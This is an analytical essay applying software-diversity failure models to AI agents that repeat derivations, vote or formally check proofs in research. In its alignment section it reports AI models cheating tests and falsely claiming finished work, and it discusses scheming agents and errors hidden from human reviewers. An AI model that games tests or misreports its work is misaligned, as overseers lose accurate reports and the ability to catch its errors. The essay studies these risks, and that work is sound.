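A mixed pair's probability of joint failure is lower than the average for the two same-method pairs by half the average of (θA − θB)², so mixing helps more when the two methods' difficulties are further apart. In Littlewood's illustration, which uses invented data on 20 demands, the estimated probability of joint failure is 0.091 for two A components, 0.076 for two B components and 0.066 for one of each. The mixed pair is the best of the three even though the covariance is positive. Multiplying the separate failure probabilities gives 0.029,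 which is misleadingly low.

Indifference between pairs is a stronger condition than equal error rates. Take two equally likely questions on which θA is 0.09 and 0.11, while θB is 0 and 0.2. Both methods fail with an average probability of 0.1. The joint failure probabilities are:

AA: (0.09² + 0.11²)/2 = 0.0101

AB: (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 0.2)/2 = 0.011

BB: (0² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.02

The mixed pair beats the average of AA and BB, as it must, but it does worse than AA. All of B's failures are on one question, which is also slightly harder than average for A. Littlewood and colleagues write that, for given version reliabilities, a pair made with different methodologies will always be more reliable on average than Eckhardt and Lee's model implies. This example shows that the claim is too strong if the comparison is with two versions made by A. Salako and Strigini (2013) state more carefully, in *When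 does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, that forcing diversity does not guarantee an improvement over Eckhardt and Lee's case unless further conditions hold.

If the laboratory already has a derivation by method A, it needs to know how likely each candidate for the second derivation is to fail when the first has failed. For method B, this probability is E[θAθB]/μA. In the example with three kinds of question, it is 0.40 for B and 0.63 for another A derivation, so B is the better choice. In the example with two questions, it is 0.11 for B and 0.101 for A, so the laboratory should use A again.

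A method's own error rate can therefore be a poor guide to its value in a pair. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the two methods that are best individually may make a worse pair than two inferior ones. Suppose that A and B each fail with probability 0.1 on each of two equally likely questions. C fails with probability 0.3 on the first question and never on the second, and D does the reverse. C and D each fail 15% of the time, against 10% for A and B, but C and D never fail together, while A and B do so with probability 0.01. A method can also be so unreliable that pairing it with a better one is worse than using the better one for both derivations, even though the two methods tend to fail on different questions.

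These results are averages over questions. If the laboratory knows which method is better on its question, it should use that method twice, because the square of the smaller difficulty is never larger than θAθB. In the example with three kinds of question, using the better method twice for each kind would lower the probability of joint failure from 0.176 for the mixed pair to 0.136. Mixing methods is useful because the laboratory usually doesn't know which method suits its question. Littlewood and colleagues observe that engineers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods, and that what they do know is usually about which mistakes people make, not how often those mistakes cause failures in use.

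### Larger groups and majority votes

For a 1-out-of-n system, the advice extends to larger groups. With three methods and five derivations, AABBC is at least as good as AAABC if the laboratory is indifferent between the methods, meaning that swapping their labels would not change its probabilities of failure. The proof uses the same idea as before. If the difficulties on a question are a, b and c, then all five derivations fail with probability a³bc for AAABC, ab³c for ABBBC and a²b²c for AABBC. The algebra gives

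a³bc + ab³c − 2a²b²c = abc(a − b)² ≥ 0

Under indifference, AAABC and ABBBC are equally good on average, so AABBC cannot be worse than either. In general, the laboratory should use every available method and spread the derivations over them as evenly as possible.

Spreading derivations evenly doesn't solve the problem of questions that are hard for every method. In the example with three kinds of question, the probability that all four derivations fail is 0.134 for AAAA, 0.091 for AAAB and 0.085 for AABB. The questions on which both methods are weak contribute 0.082 to each figure, which is nearly all of the total for AABB.

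Littlewood adds that the ranking reverses when the laboratory knows enough to choose the best arrangement of each type. The best system that uses one method three times is then more reliable than the best system that uses two methods twice each. For the same reason, repeating the better method was preferable to mixing when the laboratory knew which method suited its question.

Majority voting has no comparable rule. Littlewood and Miller found no simple result on the best choice of methods for 2-out-of-3 systems without assuming conditions that nobody could check in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that mixing methods can even make such a system worse.

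For example, suppose there are three equally likely kinds of question and three methods. Each method is always right on one kind, different for each method, and fails with probability 0.9 on the other two. So on any question, one method is certain to be right and the other two will probably fail.

| Arrangement | Probability that the majority fails | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One derivation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
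| Three derivations by one method | 0.648 | 0.486 |
| One derivation by each method | 0.81 | 0 |

When each method supplies one derivation, at least one of the three is always correct, but the correct answer loses the vote whenever the other two derivations fail. If one method supplies all three, they are all correct on the kind of question that is safe for that method, so the vote is always right on those questions. A laboratory that could recognise a correct derivation would want one from each method, while a laboratory that can only count votes would do better with a single derivation.

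This reversal depends on high failure probabilities. If three methods have difficulties a, b and c on a question, the majority fails with probability

ab(1 − 2c) + c(a + b)

If a and b move apart while their sum stays the same, their product falls, which makes the vote more reliable if c is below 1/2 and less reliable if c is above 1/2. One can show with a little more algebra that a vote among three different methods is at least as reliable as the average of the three unmixed votes, provided no method has a difficulty above 1/2 on any question.

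Mixing can still help when some difficulties are above 1/2. In the example with methods A and B, a single derivation fails with probability 0.44, and a majority vote among three A derivations fails with probability 0.45. Replacing one A derivation with a B derivation lowers the vote's failure probability to 0.39. The laboratory with two agent derivations and a simulation would therefore benefit from voting if its questions resembled those in the example.

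### When development is not independent

Both models assume independent development. Salako's thesis drops this assumption, and Salako and Strigini present the resulting formulas. They introduce *common influences*, which are events or circumstances that affect both versions and may vary unpredictably, such as an error in the specification or a change of deadline. Given the values of all these influences, the versions are again independent on each question. If the influences are unknown, one version's failure is evidence about them as well as about the question.

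Let E stand for the common influences, and let θA;E(x) and θB;E(x) be the failure probabilities on question x once their values are known. Averaging over the influences gives θA(x) and θB(x). The probability of joint failure is then

P(both fail) = μAμB + Cov(θA, θB) + the average over x of Cov(θA;E(x), θB;E(x))

The last covariance measures how the influences make the two failure probabilities rise and fall together on a single question. For two versions made by the same methodology and exposed to the same influences, the formula becomes

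P(both fail) = μ² + Var(θ) + the average over x of Var(θE(x))

The extra variance cannot be negative, so shared influences of this kind can only add to the joint failures that Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts. This strengthens their warning against assuming independence.

In the earlier example of the physicist who may mistype a sign, this extra variance accounts for the whole gap of 0.0385 between the true probability of joint failure and the probability calculated by assuming independence. The gap disappears if the physicist writes out the question afresh for each agent. Salako and Strigini prove more generally that, for identically produced versions, replacing a common influence with two separate ones that have the same distribution never increases the average probability of joint failure, provided nothing else changes.

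AI models with a common ancestor could be affected in the same way, although this extrapolates from Salako and Strigini's result, which is about software development. Suppose that on any question there is a 10% chance that a base model has absorbed a misconception. If it has, models built from it fail with probability 0.9, and if it hasn't, they fail with probability 0.1. Averaged over possible base models, every question has a difficulty of 0.18, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts that two models fail together with probability 0.18² = 0.032. That is correct for two models built from separately trained bases, if the bases' misconceptions are unrelated. Two models built from the same base fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, almost three times as often.

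Whether this departs from Eckhardt and Lee's model depends on how the laboratory defines difficulty. If it measures difficulty across models built from one base, θ already reflects the base's misconceptions, and the original formula gives 0.09. If it measures difficulty across a wide range of unrelated models but then uses two models built from the same base, the formula gives a misleadingly low figure.

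For two different methodologies, the extra covariance can have either sign. A shorter deadline probably makes every question harder for both teams, so it adds to joint failures. But a manager can also create an influence that reduces them, for instance by letting one team choose its algorithm and requiring the other to use a different one. Suppose an agent can answer a question by two routes, which fail with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and nobody knows which route is safer. If two agents each choose a route at random, each fails with probability 0.2 and they fail together with probability 0.04. If the first chooses at random and the second must take the other route, each still fails with probability 0.2, but the probability that both fail drops to 0.03. Telling the second agent which route to avoid improves the check in this case, although the two derivations are no longer independent.

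Communication between teams is harder to judge, because it can make each version better while making shared errors more likely. A team that asks about an unclear requirement may prompt a correction that helps everybody, or it may pass its own misunderstanding on to the other team. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and it considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for when such communication helps. They stress that their rules only rank alternatives and do not show how much the alternatives differ.

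### How shared testing changes difficulty

Testing changes the difficulty function because developers fix some of the faults they find, which lowers θ(x) on the inputs those faults affected. If two teams use the same test cases, the choice of cases also influences both versions, because the tests are likely to expose a fault in both or miss it in both.

Suppose that each version fails on an input with probability 0.2 before testing. A randomly chosen test suite has a 0.5 chance of covering the input, and developers who test it always fix the fault. Without testing, two versions fail together on that input with probability 0.2² = 0.04. If both teams use the same suite, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. If each team draws its own suite, each version fails with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 after testing, so the probability that both fail falls further, to 0.1² = 0.01.

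Salako and Strigini credit *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* with first showing that a shared test suite makes joint failure more likely than separate suites do, and they extend the result to any finite number of testing stages. A laboratory faces the same choice when it has agents revise their derivations until they reproduce known special cases. If every agent checks the same cases, errors that those cases cannot reveal may survive in all the derivations, so it would be better to give each agent its own selection.

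## The case that repetition fails on the questions that matter most

Both models average over questions, so the value of repetition depends on which questions a laboratory repeats. The pessimistic view adds three claims about research: questions vary widely in difficulty, the most consequential questions are mostly hard, and laboratories use repetition mainly on those. If all three are true, repetition removes few or no errors on the questions where laboratories need it, though it removes many where they hardly need it.

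There is direct evidence that difficulty varies widely. If a language model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average over a set of problems can fall much more slowly. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be 1/(k + 1), so about 1% of problems would remain unsolved after 100 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this kind of slow decline, known as a power law, occurs if and only if the distribution of success probabilities follows a power law near zero. A set of test problems with this pattern must therefore include some that the model almost never solves. Uneven difficulty would also explain why the 48 programs tested in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* failed together about 3.7 times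 as often as they would if their failures were independent.

### An example with three kinds of question

Suppose that 90% of a laboratory's questions are routine, 8% are hard and 2% are at the frontier of its field. A derivation fails with probability 0.02 on a routine question, 0.30 on a hard one and 0.70 on a frontier one. All six figures are assumptions, so the results calculated from them are hypothetical. The last three columns show how much each kind of question contributes to the laboratory's errors.

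| Kind of question | Share (assumed) | θ (assumed) | One derivation fails | Two both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.02 | 0.01800 | 0.00036 | 0.00107 |
| Hard | 8% | 0.30 | 0.02400 | 0.00720 | 0.01728 |
| Frontier | 2% | 0.70 | 0.01400 | 0.00980 | 0.01568 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.05600 | 0.01736 | 0.03403 |

The overall failure rates look fairly encouraging. A single derivation fails with probability 0.056, and a majority vote among three lowers this to 0.034. Two derivations fail together with probability 0.0174, more than five times the 0.0031 expected under independence but still well below 0.056.

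But the improvement is very uneven. Routine questions account for 32% of the errors a single derivation makes and only 2% of the cases in which two derivations both fail. Frontier questions are only 2% of all questions, yet they account for 25% of single-derivation errors and 56% of double failures. On a frontier question, a majority vote among three derivations raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.70 to 0.784.

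Unanimity is even more misleading. Three derivations of a frontier question are all wrong with probability 0.343 and all right with probability 0.027. If wrong answers always match, a unanimous answer is therefore wrong 93% of the time, and three matching values should make the laboratory less confident than one value would. Over all questions, only about one unanimous answer in 98 is wrong, because nearly all unanimous answers are to routine questions. A laboratory that applied this overall rate to a known frontier question would understate the risk of error by a factor of about 90.

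### Which questions get repeated

In the example, the usage distribution Q counts every question the laboratory asks. But few laboratories would derive a routine result three times. Researchers who study how to divide computing time among questions also favor giving more of it to hard ones. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates a question's difficulty from a language model's internal state. The model answers once if the question looks easy. If it looks hard, the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) also describes a method meant to settle easy questions early and save computation for harder ones.

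Suppose the laboratory repeats derivations for every frontier question, 15% of hard questions and just under 1% of routine ones. The questions with repeated derivations are then 20% routine, 30% hard and 50% frontier. These weights are also assumptions, and the difficulties are the same as before.

| Probability of a wrong answer | All questions | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| One derivation | 0.056 | 0.444 |
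| Majority of three | 0.034 | 0.457 |
| Majority of very many | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| Three unanimous derivations, if wrong answers always match | 0.010 | 0.371 |

Voting does harm on the questions that the laboratory repeats, even though it helps on average over all questions. Over all questions, those with a difficulty of 0.30 outnumber those of 0.70 by four to one, which meets Eckhardt and Lee's condition for a vote to help. Among repeated questions, those with a difficulty of 0.70 are more common, so the guarantee no longer applies. Adding voters increases the harm, because the majority vote of a very large group is wrong on every frontier question.

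The laboratory would get the same weights if it counted errors by severity and judged one error on a frontier question to be as bad as about 110 errors on routine questions. This seems possible when a frontier result determines how a year of detector time is used.

A laboratory that doesn't know in advance which questions are hard may repeat those on which its first derivations disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes one such method, which draws two answers to each question and then allocates the remaining budget by how much the early answers disagree. Choosing questions by disagreement shifts Q less than the weights above do. If a question has only one possible wrong answer, two derivations disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is 0.039 for a routine question and 0.42 for a hard or frontier question. Frontier questions make up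 11% of those that get a third derivation, compared with 2% of all questions. The third derivation, which decides the vote, fails 22% of the time.

Disagreement also can't distinguish hard questions from frontier ones in this case, so the laboratory would collect extra votes at the same rate on questions where they do harm as on questions where they help. If wrong answers can differ from one another, frontier questions produce more disagreement than hard ones, which at least gives the laboratory a better warning.

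### Records built on routine questions

A laboratory might defend its procedure by pointing out that it has nearly always worked. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out how much reliability can be inferred from such a record when the mix of cases changes. They had in mind nuclear reactors' emergency shutdown systems, which engineers test on several classes of simulated emergencies.

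If a system passes N tests without a failure, and the tests match the mix of cases in use, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/N. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 such tests give a limit of 0.001, but only six of those tests belong to the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the limit for the same system rises about 40-fold when calculated exactly, and 51-fold by a simpler, conservative formula. It rises because six successes are weak evidence about a class that now makes up a tenth of use.

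The simpler formula multiplies the limit by the largest ratio of any class's new share to its old share. For the laboratory, that ratio is 25, because frontier questions make up 2% of all questions but 50% of repeated ones.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that someone can tell whether each frontier answer was right. Nuclear engineers know that a simulated emergency should shut down the reactor, but a laboratory can often confirm only its routine results. In the example, a majority vote among three is wrong on about one in 845 routine questions. The laboratory could therefore see hundreds of correct votes in a row whether the difficulty of frontier questions was 0.05 or 0.70.

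Bishop and Povyakalo's remedy is to run extra tests on the rare classes. In their example, 300 more tests of the rarest class (10% more tests overall) keep the limit from rising more than 2.3-fold. A laboratory could do the same only if it had frontier questions with known answers.

A laboratory also can't assume that a result from a vote among three derivations will hold for thirty. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) finds that when language models vote on a mix of easy and hard queries, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows, or fall and then rise.

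### Undetected errors in automated alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) make a related argument about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research, and each generation helps to estimate the probability that the next is *scheming*, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

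The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nobody can safely test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then have to judge how much they can infer about the system's general behaviour. Agents that learn from flawed human judgements will repeat the flaws, and human reviewers are likely to miss the resulting errors. In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes. But an overly optimistic safety assessment may lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

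Bowkis and colleagues also argue that a set of sound papers can add up to a bad assessment. They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the theory is right, each paper has a 30% chance of being misleading, independently of the others. The chance that all ten mislead is then about 6 in a million. If there is also a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make all ten misleading, the chance rises to just over 5%. Adding more papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 5%.

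They trace such correlations to three sources. Agents may share weights (the numerical parameters set in training), architecture, training data and the biases of the training process. Human reviewers share biases of their own, and research projects share assumptions and methods.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on impossible coding tasks as evidence that errors get worse on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that a model may present a failure as a success, but not how often several models would present the same false result.

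### Correlated errors and missed errors

The difficulty models support the claim that separate AI outputs are weaker evidence than they would be if they failed independently. Weaknesses from shared training raise θ, the probability of failure on a given question, and using separate sessions doesn't lower it. The ten papers are closer to the case of common influences that Salako and Strigini describe, because they answer different questions but depend on one uncertain assumption.

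The models do not show that AI research is more correlated than human research, because that depends on whether difficulty varies more across questions for AI agents than for people. Bowkis and colleagues state in their introduction that shared weights, training processes and data add correlations that human research lacks, but their abstract says only that these "may" make AI outputs more correlated.

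They also warn that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose that each of three papers is wrong half the time, but the number of wrong papers is always zero or two. Any two of them are uncorrelated, yet knowing whether two are wrong reveals whether the third is. Eckhardt and Lee's model can't represent this case, because in it versions that fail independently in pairs also fail independently in larger groups.

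Other parts of the argument concern whether reviewers notice errors, which neither difficulty model covers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to win human approval leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to catch. As an invented example, suppose that such training halves the error rate from 0.056 to 0.028 but raises the share of errors that reviewers miss from 20% to 70%. The rate of undetected errors would then rise from 0.011 to 0.020, even if the agents' errors were uncorrelated.

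Littlewood and Miller's formula can describe such a review if the reviewer takes the place of the second method. If m(x) is the probability that the reviewer misses an error on question x, the probability of an undetected error is the average of θ(x) × m(x). Training for approval may raise m(x), which would do the most damage on questions that agents often get wrong. But the formula gives no reason to expect that training will have this effect.

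Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why reviewers may struggle. Agents may make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, use arguments that people can't follow, and produce so much work that people review it hastily. But if agents and people make different mistakes and so fail on different questions, a person who derives the result separately is less likely to share the agent's error, even though a person reading the agent's derivation may overlook it. Where it is practical, a separate human derivation could therefore be a better check than a human review.

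A task can also be hard to supervise without being hard to do, or the reverse. In *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note that "difficulty" in these models more precisely means "propensity to fail". A mathematical proof may be very hard to find but easy for a proof assistant to check. Agents may judge the relevance of an experiment correctly nine times out of ten, even though nobody can tell which judgement is wrong. The question then has a low θ, so voting would help.

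The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or formal methods. He thinks that people have a good record of evaluating such work, and that much alignment research is of this kind. He considers conceptual research much harder to judge, since people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, but he expects automated experimental work to improve the methods for judging it. He agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that the stakes are unusual, because a team can repeat a failed training run but may get no second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

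### Important questions are not always hard

The pessimistic view depends on important questions being hard, and there is some reason to expect this. Researchers tend to answer the easy important questions first, so earlier attempts have often failed on those that remain open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open mathematical problems that Bloom chose from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, so θ can be far above 1/2 on questions that mathematicians care about. But because the problems were chosen for both qualities, the result can't show that interesting problems are usually hard. Hard questions may also become easier over time. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reported in late October 2026 that 17 of the 68 had since been solved, with or without AI.

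In another collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI rates importance separately, sorting the problems into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions (*About FrontierMath*). The first problem that an AI model solved was in the "Moderately Interesting" tier, and *First AI solution on FrontierMath* (2026) reports that three models could solve it at least some of the time.

Several models may also be able to reach more significant results. One of the ten major open problems that OpenAI's Astra solved in August 2026 was whether there are *nonsofic groups*, which are groups that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) quotes a comment that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since proved through their ordinary chat interfaces that such groups exist. Mowshowitz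 adds that often the only barrier was asking the right question. But Sol and Fable had an advantage, because their users already knew which problems were worth trying.

A question can also be important because of what depends on it. The laboratory's correction term would matter even if the algebra were simple, because the result will determine how a year of detector time is used. If questions with serious consequences were equally common among routine, hard and frontier questions, weighting errors by their consequences would leave the shares at 90%, 8% and 2%, and a vote among three derivations would still lower the error rate from 0.056 to 0.034.

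### How hard is too hard

A majority vote does harm only on questions with θ above 1/2, and important questions can be hard without being that hard. A laboratory may call a question hard when agents get it wrong a third of the time. Suppose frontier questions have a difficulty of 0.45 instead of 0.70, with the other assumptions and the weights of the repeated questions unchanged. A single derivation then fails with probability 0.319, a majority of three fails with probability 0.278, and a majority of a very large number of derivations almost never fails. But the failure probability falls slowly when θ is this close to 1/2. On a frontier question, the laboratory would need about 270 derivations to reduce the probability of a wrong majority from 0.45 to 0.05.

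With the weights of the repeated questions, a vote among three is worse than a single derivation only if the difficulty of frontier questions is between about 0.62 and 0.93. Below that range, the gains on routine and hard questions outweigh any harm on frontier questions. Above it, a single derivation of a frontier question is already so likely to be wrong that voting can hardly increase the chance of error.

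Majority voting does harm on some real questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the accuracy of two small models on 57% and 66% of hard science problems, though average accuracy rose slightly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds voting neutral or harmful on the hardest questions. This harm comes from accepting the majority's answer. A laboratory that waits whenever its derivations disagree accepts a wrong answer only when they all fail. At a difficulty of 0.70, one derivation fails with probability 0.70 and two both fail with probability 0.49, so a second derivation still exposes some errors that a single one would have let through.

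## The case that repetition still pays

Researchers who extended Eckhardt and Lee's model do not treat it as an argument against redundancy. Littlewood and colleagues write that its results "do not say that diversity is ineffective", only that engineers cannot assume versions fail independently. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) say that a system that needs only one correct version is more reliable on average than a single version. They say that mathematics alone can prove this and that every experiment so far is consistent with it. They add that many people have misread Knight and Leveson's experiment as proof that diversity is useless.

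Littlewood and colleagues also call Eckhardt and Lee's model the most pessimistic case of Littlewood and Miller's. They argue that two teams will always differ in some way that affects their mistakes, so they will never find exactly the same inputs hard. A real project should therefore do better than Eckhardt and Lee predict. The earlier example with two questions shows that this does not always follow. A more serious problem is that three sessions of one AI model with the same instructions and tools are draws from a single population, so a laboratory that uses them is in exactly the position Eckhardt and Lee describe. To do better, it has to use agents that differ, for instance in their models or tools.

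Averages can understate the benefit of a second version, because a second version also protects against a first one that turns out unusually bad. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical process whose programs fail on 1 demand in 1,000 on average, but engineers can be 99% confident only that a particular program fails on no more than 1 in 100. Adding a second version halves the average failure rate, but it lowers the 99% confidence limit tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. This can happen if the better programs all fail on the same few demands, while the extra faults in the worse programs affect different demands. A laboratory that relies on one simulation code for years could gain the same kind of protection from a second code.

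Majority voting helps on every question with a difficulty below 1/2, and many hard questions may be in that range. At a difficulty of 0.30, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.216, a majority of 11 with probability 0.078 and a majority of 21 with probability about 0.026. In the earlier example with routine, hard and frontier questions, the hard ones have this difficulty and account for 43% of a single derivation's errors. If the laboratory took a majority vote of 21 derivations on every question, its overall error rate would fall from 0.056 to 0.022, even though the vote would be wrong on 97% of frontier questions.

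### Three rules for accepting an answer

A laboratory can also choose how to combine several derivations into an answer, which can matter more than how many it has. In software, a recovery block runs one version of a program at a time and puts its output through an acceptance test. If the output fails, the system returns to its earlier state and tries another version. A laboratory that can recognise a correct answer can do the same, and then needs only one correct derivation. If 90% of derivations of a question fail, the chance that at least one of 20 is correct is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, whereas the chance that a majority are correct is less than one in a million.

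The table compares this rule with two others, using three derivations for each. It assumes a perfect check and, for the other two rules, the worst case, in which wrong answers always match.

| Difficulty | Rule | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | One checked success | 0.973 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 0.30 | Majority vote | 0.784 | 0.216 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Any disagreement blocks acceptance | 0.343 | 0.027 | 0.630 |
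| 0.70 | One checked success | 0.657 | 0 | 0.343 |
| 0.70 | Majority vote | 0.216 | 0.784 | 0 |
| 0.70 | Any disagreement blocks acceptance | 0.027 | 0.343 | 0.630 |

At a difficulty of 0.70, the same three derivations give the laboratory a right answer 66% of the time if it can check them, 22% of the time if it takes the majority answer, and 3% of the time if it requires all three to agree.

Blocking a result when two derivations disagree requires no answer key, but it often leaves the laboratory without an answer. At a difficulty of 0.70, requiring agreement cuts the errors let through from 70% to at most 49%. Both derivations are right in only 9% of cases. In the other 42%, exactly one is right, so the laboratory gets a warning but no answer.

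If wrong answers always match, a second derivation prevents an error with probability θ(1 − θ) and causes a delay with probability 2θ(1 − θ). Leaving aside the work it takes, the second derivation is worthwhile whenever a delay does less than half as much harm as acting on a wrong answer. The difficulty θ cancels out, so the laboratory can apply this rule without knowing how hard its question is. If some wrong answers differ, the case for a second derivation is stronger, because it then turns some of the remaining errors into delays. For a laboratory about to commit a year of detector time, a few weeks of further checking would easily meet the condition.

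### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the clearest examples of answers that a machine can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who regards such claims as unverified until other people can use the model.

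If OpenAI's account is right and each family correctly answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems, so their average difficulty is near 0.9. A majority vote among many derivations would then fail on at least four in five problems. Repeated attempts with a reliable check might do much better. If every problem had a difficulty of 0.9, 20 attempts at each would solve 88% of them. But the average would be the same if the model always solved 9% of the problems and never solved the rest, and then more attempts would not help.

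OpenAI published formal proofs of many of the results in the proof assistant Lean. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share of main results with such proofs at about 42%. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about those not checked in Lean.

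Formally checking a proof can take less time than finding it. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it.

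### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement written in Lean's language, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose a theorem should cover every smooth flow, but the translation into Lean adds a condition that no flow can satisfy. Lean would accept a proof of the translated theorem, because any claim about every member of an empty set is true. Somebody who understands the problem has to read the formal statement and its definitions to catch this mistake.

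Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. This confirmed the claim but did not check the proof Astra had been given.

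Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Having two distinct proofs would not undermine the theorem, but a mathematician who wanted to use the paper's lemma in other work could not rely on the Lean check.

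They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. If they are right, no automatic translator can be faithful to every text.

If somebody formalised the derivation of a laboratory's correction term, a proof assistant could check every step from the starting equations to the final value, but not whether those equations describe what happens in the detector.

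### Alignment research with a score

Benchmarks are a less exact check than formal proofs, but they also let a laboratory keep one good result from many attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception and sycophancy, which the paper defines as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training a model with it, and a separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour, so most could fail as long as a good one could be identified from the scores.

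For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For the seven behaviours on which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues caution that the researchers could not refine their ideas, and that the highest of 150 noisy scores is likely to be too high.

The agents read one another's results on a shared forum, and on some behaviours they converged on one approach. For example, 98% of the methods against sycophancy used the same kind of training. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the best method closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison only suggests that the forum helped. Communication can weaken the evidence when a laboratory relies on agreement,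 but if it relies on an external score, agents can safely share what they learn, provided that they do not also share ways of cheating the test.

### Checkers have hard questions too

A pessimist can accept these results and reply that much alignment research has no comparable check. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating research that is harder to supervise. A failure that nobody has observed has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. External checks also seem rare outside alignment. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that none from the language-model era had an externally validated check within its research loop.

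People also have to design the check. Chen and colleagues wrote in the original version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version drops "objective" and refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks in advance and may choose badly.

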